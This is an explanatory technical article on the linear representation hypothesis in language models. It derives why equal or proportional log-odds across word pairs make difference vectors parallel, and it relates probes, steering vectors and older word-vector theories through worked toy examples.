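# When a concept has one direction in a language model: log-odds, parallel difference vectors and steering-vector transfer

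## Concepts, log-odds and difference vectors in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses that vector to compute a probability for every word that could come next. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property that people recognise in language, such as male versus female or French versus English, corresponds to a single direction in the space of these vectors. In the standard example, subtracting the model's vector for "king" from its vector for "queen" gives the step from king to queen. The question is whether the step from "man" to "woman" is the same, and if so, why.

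Researchers have asked this since at least 2013, when Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found regularities of this kind in the vectors of a recurrent network, an older type of language model. Results since then have been mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but below 30% on a larger benchmark. Interest in the hypothesis still grew. By their count, the number of new papers using its name rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025.

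The training objective depends on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how its vectors are arranged, so the two steps need not agree. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) stress in *All or None* that two models can have different vectors and still produce identical probabilities. If the two steps do agree, the explanation presumably lies in the probabilities themselves or in how training produces them.

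### From vectors to probabilities

A model works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The smallest version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, and its vectors have 4,096 entries each. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) found that LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no single vector and anyone collecting word pairs has to leave it out.

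Every prediction involves two kinds of vector. From the text so far, x, the model computes a context vector, f(x). It also stores an output vector, g(y), for each token y that it can produce, and this one stays the same whatever the text. (The papers call the two embeddings and unembeddings.) To score a token, the model takes the dot product f(x)·g(y): it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax rule then turns scores into probabilities:

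p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is an awkward term, since it depends on the whole vocabulary at once. But it is the same for any two tokens in the same context, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y₁)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀))

ln [p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

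The theory of concept directions depends on the identity in the last line. Its left side is the log-odds of y₁ against y₀, which is zero when the two tokens are equally likely and positive when y₁ is more likely. Each one-unit increase in the log-odds multiplies the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₀'s by about 2.7. The right side is the dot product of the context vector and the difference between two fixed vectors.

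As a toy example, let f(x) = (1, 2), g(king) = (2, 1) and g(queen) = (1, 1). The scores are 4 for "king" and 3 for "queen", so the log-odds of queen against king are −1, and "king" is about 2.7 times as likely. The dot product of f(x) with the difference g(queen) − g(king) = (−1, 0) is also −1. The theory uses log-odds rather than raw probabilities because the log-odds between two words don't depend on any other word. If the model also gave half of its probability to "monarch", both "king" and "queen" would become less likely, but the log-odds between them would stay at −1.

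A language model computes its context vector in a series of layers, often several dozen. The identity is exact only for the output of the last layer because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the softmax rule applies to that output. People often read or alter a model's vectors in the middle layers, where they cannot simply rely on the identity.

### Concepts, pairs and neutral contexts

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" differ in two concepts, sex and language, and one can change either without changing the other. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot be changed independently in this way, because no word can be both the French and the Russian version of the same word.

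Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use a stricter notion of a concept. In their model of language, every concept is a yes-or-no property, and each token corresponds to a complete list of answers that no other token shares. They assume this for simplicity, and it guarantees that, for any concept, some tokens differ in that concept and in nothing else. In real vocabularies, one token can have several uses. A king is also a chess piece and a playing card. In LLaMA-2, the French words "bas" and "est" are also fragments of "basalt" and "estuary", and Park and colleagues say that this sort of overlap adds a lot of noise to their results.

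Two words that differ in only one concept form a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "always" and "Always". Whole texts can also form a pair, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Text pairs are hard to construct because changing one thing in a sentence tends to change others, so most research starts from word pairs. Word pairs are also limited in number. Park and colleagues had 63 usable pairs for singular and plural, 11 for male and female, and 4 for pronouns and their possessives (such as "he" and "his").

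The difference vector of a pair of words is the output vector of one word minus that of the other, for example g(queen) − g(king). Swapping the words reverses its direction. Jiang and colleagues call these differences "steering vectors". Elsewhere, a steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to change its output, and the term has only that meaning from here on. A difference vector is calculated from the model's table of output vectors, whether or not anyone uses it to change the activations.

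A context is neutral for a concept if it leaves that concept open. Jiang and colleagues use "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which is neutral for male versus female but not for royal versus common, because the next word must relate to royalty but can be male or female. "She ruled for forty years and was a much-loved" is not neutral for either concept. The first text is still neutral for male versus female if a model gives "king" a much higher probability than "queen", as long as both can follow.

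### Angles and projections

The usual way to compare the direction of the step from king to queen with that of the step from man to woman is cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the steps. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

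The toy model also shows why the log-odds must be compared in more than one context. Suppose we add g(man) = (0, 3) and g(woman) = (0, 2.5). In the context (1, 2), the log-odds of woman against man are 5 − 6 = −1, the same as for queen against king. But the difference vectors are (0, −0.5) for woman and man and (−1, 0) for queen and king, so their cosine similarity is 0. In a second context, f(x) = (1, 0), the log-odds are still −1 for queen against king but 0 for woman against man. If the log-odds agree across enough neutral contexts, the difference vectors must be parallel, at least in the part of the space that those contexts cover.

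Cosine similarity depends partly on the coordinates used to write the model down, which is a weakness. The softmax rule uses only the dot products of context vectors with output vectors. Suppose somebody multiplied the first entry of every context vector by ten and divided the first entry of every output vector by ten. Every dot product would stay the same, and so would every prediction. Parallel difference vectors would remain parallel, but other angles would generally change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) build on this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, with a general argument that none of the usual versions of the hypothesis needs a notion of angle, although the usual evidence for them does.

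Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps only the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. The vectors (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) have a cosine similarity of about −0.29, but projecting either one onto the plane of the first two entries gives (2, 1, 0), so the projections have a cosine similarity of 1. Two difference vectors can therefore be parallel within a subspace and far from parallel overall. Marconato and colleagues define parallelism relative to a subspace in this way. Parallelism is less informative in a smaller subspace, because fewer dimensions remain in which the vectors can differ, and on a single line any two nonzero projections are parallel.

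### Three claims that go by one name

"The model represents gender linearly" can mean at least three things, which Park and colleagues separate as follows:

- Subspace: the difference vectors of all counterfactual pairs for the concept lie along one common direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries of the context vector, gives the log-odds of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the context vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were.

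If all three hold together, a person could average the difference vectors from a dozen word pairs and use the result to measure the concept in the model, or change it, in any text. Park and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Long live the", where LLaMA-2's most likely next word is "king". When they added a vector built from the male–female word pairs, "queen" became the most likely at a modest strength. People who want to monitor or control models hope that this works in general, including for concepts such as truthfulness or the refusal of harmful requests.

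Parallel difference vectors yield a readout. If every difference vector for a concept is a positive multiple of one vector u, then by the softmax identity the log-odds for every pair are a positive multiple of f(x)·u, so the same weights work for every pair. The converse is less safe, because a probe trained on labelled examples can also pick up features that correlate with the concept. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to detect text about men, whereas difference vectors between translated words would not carry that information.

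An accurate probe at a layer does not guarantee that steering will work there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. The probe classified examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet adding a steering vector at the early layers had no effect on the output. The softmax identity does not apply at those early layers, so this result does not contradict the theory.

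A successful probe also does not identify a unique direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of how models fail on medical questions, compares probe weights with vectors made by contrasting groups of examples. The two sets of vectors pointed in clearly different directions but classified three kinds of failure equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against roughly 34% for a random control). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into simpler features and switches some of them off in the model. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features selected partly by how active they were.

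Part of the trouble is that a readout and an added vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the rewritten model, context vectors are stretched tenfold in the first entry. A vector added to a context vector must therefore be ten times larger in that entry to have the same effect, while a probe's weight there must be ten times smaller to give the same reading. Yao and colleagues conclude that converting a readout into an added vector, or the reverse, requires choosing a geometry first. Difference vectors are the same kind of object as probes, because output vectors shrink where context vectors stretch.

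The standard practice is to add a probe's weights directly to a context vector, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. This pushes the concept in the right direction, but it also shifts the score of every other token whose output vector is not at right angles to the added vector. After "He is my", a clean change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. When the researchers used the standard method on Gemma-3-4B to change verbs from forms like "maintain" to forms like "maintains", much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to" partway through the change.

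## Why equal log-odds make difference vectors parallel

Jiang and colleagues argue that good predictions alone can make a language model's difference vectors parallel, even though nobody trains the model for this. They set up a deliberately simple model of how words and texts relate to concepts, and prove a theorem about any next-word predictor that has learned the right log-odds in it. Several explanations of word vectors from before large language models also relied on matching probability ratios. Jiang and colleagues add a link between the geometry and the way concepts depend on one another.

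### A simplified model of language

Jiang and colleagues call their set-up the latent conditional model. "Latent" means that the concepts sit behind the text, where nobody observes them directly. There are m concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. That makes 2^m complete lists of values, and each list has its own token. With the three concepts royal, adult and female, for example, eight words would do:

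| royal | adult | female = 0 | female = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | king | queen |
| 1 | 0 | prince | princess |
| 0 | 1 | man | woman |
| 0 | 0 | boy | girl |

Each row is a counterfactual pair for the concept female. The question is whether all four pairs have parallel difference vectors.

A text usually determines the values of fewer concepts than a word does. It determines a concept's value if every list of values that could have produced the text has the same value for that concept. Otherwise the value is unknown, written as ⋄. A text can therefore also be represented as a list, but each entry has three possible values instead of two. With the table's concepts, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" becomes (1, 1, ⋄) if we ignore child kings. Three concepts allow 27 such lists. Nine of them are neutral for female, meaning that their entry for it is ⋄. These include (⋄, ⋄, ⋄), which represents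 a text that determines none of the three concepts.

The unknown values follow a probability distribution that depends only on the fixed ones. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the probability of "queen" is the probability that a word is female given that it is royal and adult. Concepts can influence one another, and a graph records which ones do. Each concept depends directly only on its neighbours in the graph. If all the concepts are independent, the graph has no links.

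This is a drastic simplification, because evidence about a concept in real text often comes in degrees. It implies that two texts that fix the same concepts always lead to the same prediction. For example, "queen" would have to be equally likely after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "In Victorian London, the ruler was a", unless the list of concepts includes one that distinguishes the two texts.

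The predictor has no layers. It stores one context vector f(d) for each list d, which may contain unknowns, and one output vector g(c) for each complete list c, and it computes probabilities with the softmax rule. For three concepts, there are 27 context vectors and 8 output vectors, all of which training can change freely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning the probabilities and does not depend on a particular architecture. But like the softmax identity, the result applies only to the output of a real model's last layer.

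### The theorem and its proof

Take one concept, female, and let Δ stand for the difference vector of any of its pairs, always female minus male. The log-odds condition is that in every neutral context d, and for every pair,

ln [p̂(female word | d) / p̂(male word | d)] = λ, where λ = ln [p(female) / p(male)]

Here p̂ is the predictor's probability and p is the true one. Each concept has a single λ, which is the same for every pair and every neutral context. For example, if male words are three times as common as female ones, λ is ln(1/3), or about −1.099. We can expect a well-trained predictor to meet the condition if the concepts are independent, but otherwise the condition is a much stronger assumption.

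**Theorem.** If the log-odds condition holds for a concept, then all its difference vectors have parallel projections onto the span of the neutral context vectors.

The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be reached by scaling and adding them. The projection is necessary because the condition doesn't constrain directions at right angles to all neutral context vectors. This result is Theorem 3 in the preprint by Jiang and colleagues and Theorem 3.2 in the version published in the proceedings of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference.

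The proof uses only the softmax identity and a little geometry. Let Δ be the difference vector from king to queen and Δ′ the difference vector from man to woman.

1. By the softmax identity, f(d)·Δ is the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in context d. By the log-odds condition, this equals λ in every neutral context.
2. For the same reasons, f(d)·Δ′ = λ in every neutral context.
3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives f(d)·(Δ − Δ′) = 0. So Δ − Δ′ is at right angles to every neutral context vector, and therefore to everything in their span.
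4. The projection of such a vector onto the span is zero. Hence Δ and Δ′ have the same projection.

The paper takes a longer route, which also produces the shared vector. It starts from vectors u₁, …, uₖ that have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the neutral context vectors. Each of them is some combination of neutral context vectors:

uⱼ = Σ a(j, d) f(d), summing over all neutral contexts d

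The weights a(j, d) have nothing to do with any word pair. The component of a difference vector along uⱼ is then

Δ·uⱼ = Σ a(j, d) (f(d)·Δ) = λ Σ a(j, d)

Nothing on the right depends on the pair, so all pairs have the same component along u₁, the same component along u₂, and so on. Anyone who knew λ and the neutral context vectors could calculate the projected difference vector without looking up a single word. (Readers who check this against the original will find that the appendix subtracts in the opposite order from the main text and that one expression there has the wrong sign. Neither affects the result.)

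### An example with four words

Two concepts, female and royal, are enough to see the theorem at work. Suppose the output vectors are

g(man) = (0, 0), g(woman) = (1, 0), g(king) = (0, 1), g(queen) = (1, 1)

and a text that fixes neither concept has the context vector (−1.099, −1.386). The scores of the four words are 0, −1.099, −1.386 and −2.485. Their exponentials are 1, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12, which add up to 5/3. Dividing by that sum gives the probabilities in the first row below. The second row is for a text that fixes royal, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", and the third is for a text that fixes female and leaves royal open.

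| Context vector | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, woman against man | Log-odds, queen against king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.099, −1.386) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| (−1.099, 6) | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.748 | 0.249 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| (6, −1.386) | 0.0020 | 0.798 | 0.0005 | 0.200 | 6 | 6 |

The first two contexts are neutral for female, and in both of them the odds of female against male are 1 to 3 for both pairs. In the royal context, "man" and "woman" have almost no probability left, but the condition still applies to their ratio. (In the latent conditional model itself, both would have a probability of exactly zero and the ratio would be undefined.)

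Now suppose that someone knows these two neutral context vectors and λ, but none of the output vectors. The difference vector w = (w₁, w₂) has to satisfy two equations:

−1.099w₁ − 1.386w₂ = −1.099

−1.099w₁ + 6w₂ = −1.099

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 7.386w₂ = 0, so w₂ is 0 and the only solution is (1, 0). This equals both woman minus man and queen minus king. The two context vectors span the whole plane, so the projection changes nothing here.

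If g(queen) were (1, 2), the step from king to queen would be (1, 1). It would no longer be parallel to the step from man to woman, and their cosine similarity would fall to 0.71. The odds of queen against king would be 1 to 12 in the first context and about 134 to 1 in the royal one, while the odds of woman against man would stay at 1 to 3 in both. The royal context would therefore raise the odds of the female word for one pair but not for the other.

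Both neutral context vectors have the same first entry, −1.099, because the log-odds condition gives every neutral context vector the same dot product with the shared difference vector. Neutral contexts can differ from one another only in directions perpendicular to that vector. The theorem therefore determines the part of the difference vector that sets the concept's base rate. It does not follow that this part also responds when a text mentions "she" or "her", because such texts are not neutral.

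When a concept is perfectly balanced, all the projected difference vectors are zero, so they are parallel only in a trivial sense and have no usable direction. For example, if male and female words were equally common, λ would be 0, and the neutral context vectors would be (0, −1.386) and (0, 6). These span only the vertical axis, and the projection of (1, 0) onto that axis is the zero vector.

### More than parallel, from less than the condition

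The proof shows that the projected difference vectors are equal, so they have the same length as well as the same direction. Within the span, the vector for king plus the difference vector from man to woman equals the vector for queen. Word-analogy tests depend on this. Lee and colleagues describe how a tester answers "man is to woman as king is to what?" by calculating woman − man + king and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If the difference vectors are parallel but very different in length, this calculation can lead to the wrong word.

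The log-odds condition also implies that the projected vectors have equal length, which cosine similarity does not measure. If a trained model's projected vectors were parallel but clearly unequal in length, the condition would be false for that model, and something else would have to explain why they are parallel.

The proof needs a weaker assumption than the theorem makes. Step 3 requires only that the two pairs have equal log-odds within each neutral context. The shared value can vary between contexts and need not match the concept's overall frequency. For example, if every pair had female-to-male odds of 1 to 3 in royal contexts and 1 to 1 in common ones, the projections would still be equal.

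Unlike the original condition, this weaker requirement has a converse. If two difference vectors have the same projection, they have the same dot product with every neutral context vector, because the components orthogonal to their span contribute nothing. So the projections are equal if and only if all pairs have the same log-odds in each neutral context. Checking a real model therefore only requires comparing word pairs with each other, not knowing the true frequency of a concept.

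The point matters most for concepts that depend on others. Jiang and colleagues prove a second theorem for these concepts, in which the log-odds may vary with the values of the concept's neighbours in the graph. The theorem shows that, across contexts that fix all of the neighbours, the projected difference vectors lie in a space of at most 2^n dimensions, where n is the number of neighbours. The limit is one dimension with no neighbours, as in the first theorem, and eight dimensions with three neighbours.

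Taken literally, their assumption implies a stronger result. If the context alone sets the log-odds for every pair, then by the argument above all the projections must be equal, however many neighbours there are. The sum at the end of their proof is in fact the same for every pair. But this stronger result is only as believable as the assumption is for pairs that the context rules out. After a text that fixes royal, the odds between "man" and "woman" would have to match those between royal words, although neither "man" nor "woman" should follow and the training data contain no examples from which to learn that ratio.

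### Parallel means proportional

Marconato and colleagues do without concepts altogether. Their result is about any four tokens, and they note that even the difference vectors of meaningless strings could be parallel if the probabilities had the right symmetry. It is also exact in both directions. For tokens y₀, y₁, y₂ and y₃, their Lemma 8 is as follows:

**Lemma.** The difference vectors g(y₁) − g(y₀) and g(y₃) − g(y₂) are parallel in the subspace that affects predictions if and only if there is a number β, not equal to zero, such that for every text s

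ln [p(y₁|s) / p(y₀|s)] = β · ln [p(y₃|s) / p(y₂|s)]

The subspace that affects predictions, N, leaves out the parts of difference vectors that never change a probability. In one of the paper's examples, the vocabulary has only three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first entry of the context vector adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels in the softmax and only the second entry affects the probabilities. N is therefore the vertical axis. If the context vectors and the differences between output vectors each span the whole space, N is the whole space and the lemma is about parallel vectors in the ordinary sense.

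The proof resembles the one above. Let Δ and Δ′ be the two difference vectors. If Δ and βΔ′ have the same component in N, then their dot products with any context vector are equal, because the parts outside N have no effect. The log-odds are therefore proportional. Conversely, if the log-odds are proportional with factor β, then f(s)·(Δ − βΔ′) = 0 for every text s. Δ − βΔ′ is then at right angles to every context vector, so it never influences a prediction and has no component in N.

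Proportional log-odds are a weaker requirement than equal log-odds. In the four-word example, suppose g(queen) were (2, 1). The step from king to queen would then be (2, 0), which has the same direction as the step from man to woman and twice the length. In a context where the odds of woman against man are 1 to 3, the odds of queen against king would be 1 to 9. In the context that fixes female, the log-odds would be 6 for woman against man and 12 for queen against king. The equal log-odds condition would fail because the two pairs have different log-odds in every context, but the difference vectors would still be parallel, with β = 2 for queen and king relative to woman and man.

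In a real vocabulary, β would measure how much evidence shifts one word pair's log-odds compared with another's. For example, many people call a woman who acts an "actor", so a text about a woman might raise the log-odds of "actress" against "actor" less than the log-odds of "woman" against "man". If the shift were smaller by the same factor in every context, the two pairs' difference vectors would still point in the same direction.

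The number β can also be negative. Comparing woman minus man with king minus queen gives β = −1, and these vectors are parallel under the definition of Marconato and colleagues even though they point in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues define a linearly represented concept more strictly, requiring all its difference vectors to be positive multiples of one vector. Under this stricter definition, a concept has one direction only if β is positive whenever both pairs are in the same order. Marconato and colleagues exclude β = 0 because the zero vector would otherwise be parallel to every vector, while no nonzero vector would be parallel to it.

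In another respect the lemma's condition is stricter than the theorem's, because its equation has to hold in every text, including those that settle the concept. The same proof works for neutral texts alone, with their span in place of N, but the requirement is then very easy to meet, since each pair only needs constant log-odds of its own. Suppose that in neutral texts the odds were always 1 to 3 for woman against man and always 1 to 6 for queen against king. Two nonzero constants are always proportional, so the projections of the difference vectors onto the neutral span would be parallel, with different lengths.

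Whether these two pairs are also parallel in N depends on the other texts. For example, the odds of "queen" against "king" might be half the odds of "woman" against "man" in every text, neutral or not, because "queen" is a rarer word. The log-odds of the two pairs then differ by a constant, about 0.69, so their ratio is not constant and, by the lemma, the difference vectors are not parallel.

Some real models can store such a difference in a single entry. Marconato and colleagues explain that a model can have a fixed bias for each token, which it adds to the token's score whatever the text. To fit this into the softmax formula, they give every context vector an extra entry that is always 1 and put the bias in the matching entry of the output vector. In the four-word example, with the extra entry written last, the step from man to woman would be (1, 0, 0) and the step from king to queen (1,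 0, −0.69). Their cosine similarity is 0.82, even though any change in the text shifts the log-odds of both pairs equally. Leaving out the bias entry would bring it back to 1. A moderate cosine similarity can therefore come from a difference in how common two words are, without the model handling the concept differently for the two pairs.

The lemma ties a condition on vectors to a condition on probabilities alone, so if two models make identical predictions, difference vectors that are parallel in N in one model are also parallel in N in the other. Marconato and colleagues prove this in a separate theorem. It holds even if one model's vectors have more entries than the other's. This doesn't extend outside N, so difference vectors that are fully parallel in one model can point in different directions in the other.

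## Checking whether a concept meets the log-odds condition

The log-odds condition concerns probabilities, so anyone who can read a model's next-word probabilities can check it without looking at any vectors. Whether a concept is likely to meet the condition depends on how it co-occurs with other concepts in the training text.

### Independent concepts

Suppose that a fifth of the people in the training text are royal, a quarter are female, and the two properties are independent. In a context that reveals neither property, the probability of "queen" is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and that of "king" is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The shared factor of 0.2 cancels, leaving odds of 1 to 3. The odds of "woman" to "man" are the same, because their shared factor of 0.8 also cancels. If the context establishes that the person is royal, the factor for "queen" and "king" rises from 0.2 to 1, but their odds stay at 1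 to 3. This cancellation is why Jiang and colleagues can say that jointly independent concepts meet the condition, provided the model has learned the true probabilities.

For female to meet the log-odds condition, it must be independent of the other concepts in combination, but those concepts can depend on one another, so the theorem requires less than joint independence. Being independent of each concept separately is not enough. For example, suppose there are as many adults as children, and royals and commoners are equally frequent in both groups. Women and girls make up 75% of royal adults and 75% of commoner children, but only 25% of royal children and 25% of commoner adults. Half of all royals, commoners, adults and children are then female, but the odds are 3 to 1 for "queen" against "king" and 1 to 3 for "princess" against "prince".

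Real concepts are rarely independent in this sense, since nurses, soldiers and monarchs have different sex ratios. Jiang and colleagues describe matching log-odds under every possible conditioning as a "stringent" requirement. With three concepts, each concept has four word pairs and nine neutral contexts, so 36 log-odds must be equal. With ten concepts, each has 512 word pairs and 19,683 neutral contexts, so about ten million log-odds must be equal. Jiang and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-2 measure angles between vectors, so they don't show whether that model meets the condition.

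### What dependence does to the vectors

In the table below, royals are always 20% of people and women are always 25% of commoners, but the share of women among royals varies. The probabilities are for a context that leaves open whether the person is royal and whether they are a woman.

| Women among royals | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, woman against man | Log-odds, queen against king |
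|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.099 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | −1.099 | −2.197 |

If half of royals are women, the projected difference vectors cannot be parallel. The open context vector has a dot product of −1.099 with the step from man to woman and 0 with the step from king to queen. If one projection were a nonzero multiple of the other, the same would be true of these dot products, and no multiple of 0 is −1.099. (The projected step from king to queen could be the zero vector, but then it has no direction at all.)

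If a tenth of royals are women, the odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 to 9. The log-odds are then exactly double those of "woman" against "man", where the odds are 1 to 3. The difference vectors can still be parallel, with the step from king to queen twice as long as the step from man to woman, but only if the log-odds are double in every other context as well. This condition is hard to meet. If a prompt taken from a women's magazine triples the odds of "woman" against "man", to 1 to 1, those log-odds become 0. Double 0 is 0, so the odds of "queen" against "king" would also have to reach 1 to 1, a ninefold increase.

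By Bayes's theorem, evidence that bears equally on two pairs adds the same amount to the log-odds of both. So if royals and commoners differ only in how many of them are women, the difference between the two pairs' log-odds should stay constant, rather than their ratio. In the magazine example, the odds for royals would go from 1:9 to 1:3, and the difference in log-odds would stay at 1.099.

Statisticians call that difference the log odds ratio. It is zero exactly when two yes-or-no properties are independent. So comparing queen and king with woman and man tests whether sex and rank are independent among those four words within a given context.

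### Concepts that depend on their neighbours

The second theorem of Jiang and colleagues (Theorem 10 in the preprint) limits the projected difference vectors to at most 2^n dimensions for a concept with n neighbours in the graph, which is a Markov random field. The theorem covers only contexts that fix all of the neighbours, so it excludes the fully open context in the table above. It assumes that, in each context it covers, the log-odds of every pair equal λ(σ), the concept's true log-odds when its neighbours have the values σ.

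The proof has three steps, with the same notation as for the first theorem.

1. The component of a difference vector Δ along uⱼ is Σ a(j, d) (f(d)·Δ), summing over the contexts d. The weights a(j, d) do not depend on the word pair.
2. By the assumption, f(d)·Δ = λ(σ), where σ is the list of values that d gives the neighbours.
3. Grouping the contexts by σ gives projected Δ = Σ λ(σ) v(σ). Each v(σ) is the sum of a(j, d) uⱼ over all j and over the contexts with those values.

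The proof ends by counting the 2^n vectors v(σ). But neither λ(σ) nor v(σ) depends on the word's other concepts, such as whether it is royal, so the projections are all the same. The bound is correct, but under the assumption as written the dimension is at most one. Jiang and colleagues kept both the assumption and the proof in their ICML version.

The assumption probably isn't the one that the bound needs. Take female with royal as its only neighbour, and let women again be 10% of royals and 25% of commoners. A text that fixes royal determines the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and a text that fixes common determines those of "woman" against "man". The training text leaves the other two combinations open, and the geometry depends on what the model does there:

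| Rule for the missing log-odds | Royal context: queen/king, woman/man | Common context: queen/king, woman/man | Projected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the context's rank (the assumption as written) | −2.197, −2.197 | −1.099, −1.099 | equal |
| Use the word's own rank | −2.197, −1.099 | −2.197, −1.099 | parallel, one twice as long |
| Set them to 0 | −2.197, 0 | 0, −1.099 | not parallel |

The last rule produces two dimensions, which is the bound for one neighbour. In general, the bound holds if the log-odds depend only on the context and the word pair's neighbour values. Pairs with the same neighbour values then have the same projection, so n neighbours give at most 2^n different vectors.

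Even so, the bound quickly stops being informative as the number of neighbours grows. With four neighbours it allows 16 dimensions, but the difference vectors of eleven male–female word pairs cannot span more than 11 anyway. With twelve neighbours it allows 4,096, the full dimension of the smallest LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues mention that an earlier experiment found several directions for truthfulness. Their theorem would be consistent with that finding, but under its stated assumption it gives no reason to expect more than one direction.

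### The older condition on word vectors

Researchers who studied word vectors before large language models relied on a condition similar to the log-odds condition. It goes back to Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), whose *GloVe* method builds vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish ice from steam, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. They concluded that vectors should encode such ratios, and required each ratio to depend on the two words being compared only through the difference between their vectors. Since words and contexts can swap roles, this requirement led them to a formula much like the softmax identity, in which the dot product of the difference vector with a context word's vector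 is the logarithm of the ratio.

For a concept such as female, the corresponding condition is that for every word χ in the vocabulary

p(χ|queen) / p(χ|king) ≈ p(χ|woman) / p(χ|man)

where p(χ|queen) is the probability of finding χ near "queen". Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explain why this is plausible. Neutral words like "food" should be about equally likely near either member of a pair, while "Henry" should favour the male word and "Elizabeth" the female one, whichever pair it is.

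These probabilities run in the opposite direction from a language model's, from the word to its surroundings. Bayes's theorem converts one into the other:

ln [p(χ|queen) / p(χ|king)] = ln [p(queen|χ) / p(king|χ)] − ln [p(queen) / p(king)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds in context χ minus the log-odds without any context. The older condition therefore requires each context to shift the log-odds of all pairs by the same amount, whatever their starting values. Pairs can have different base rates, so the case in which half of royals are women can meet the older condition even though it fails the log-odds condition. But the older condition has to hold in every context, including "she" and "Elizabeth", not just in neutral ones.

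The theories differ mainly in how they derive parallel vectors from this condition. Arora and colleagues object that GloVe's derivation assumes the linear structure it is meant to explain, because Pennington and colleagues put vector differences into the formula rather than deriving them. They also found an average error of 17% when they fitted their own vectors to pointwise mutual information (PMI, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than by chance). Errors of that size can exceed the gap between the best answer to an analogy question and the runner-up.

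They instead model the topic of a text as a vector that drifts slowly through space, and each word appears with a probability that depends on the dot product of its vector with the current topic. They assume that word vectors spread out evenly in all directions and that the ratio condition holds with some noise. Each word χ then gives one noisy equation for the same difference vector. With n words and d dimensions, there are far more equations than unknowns, so much of the noise averages out. The relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), which is about 0.07 for 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words in their experiments. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption of evenly spread vectors, arguing that it would give the table of PMI values d identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues in real text vary widely.

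Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney took a different approach in 2017, based on paraphrase: a word like "queen" can stand in for a set of words if it has the same surroundings as the set. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, borrowed the idea but rejected three of its assumptions: that all words are equally common, that the word2vec program learns true conditional probabilities, and that more than two words never occur together. Their own version keeps track of the error. As Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes it, the PMI of the set {a, b} with a word c is PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) plus the term

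ln [p(a, b|c) / (p(a|c) p(b|c))] − ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This term compares how strongly a and b depend on each other near c and in general. It is zero if they are independent in both cases, so independence plays the same role here as in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues.

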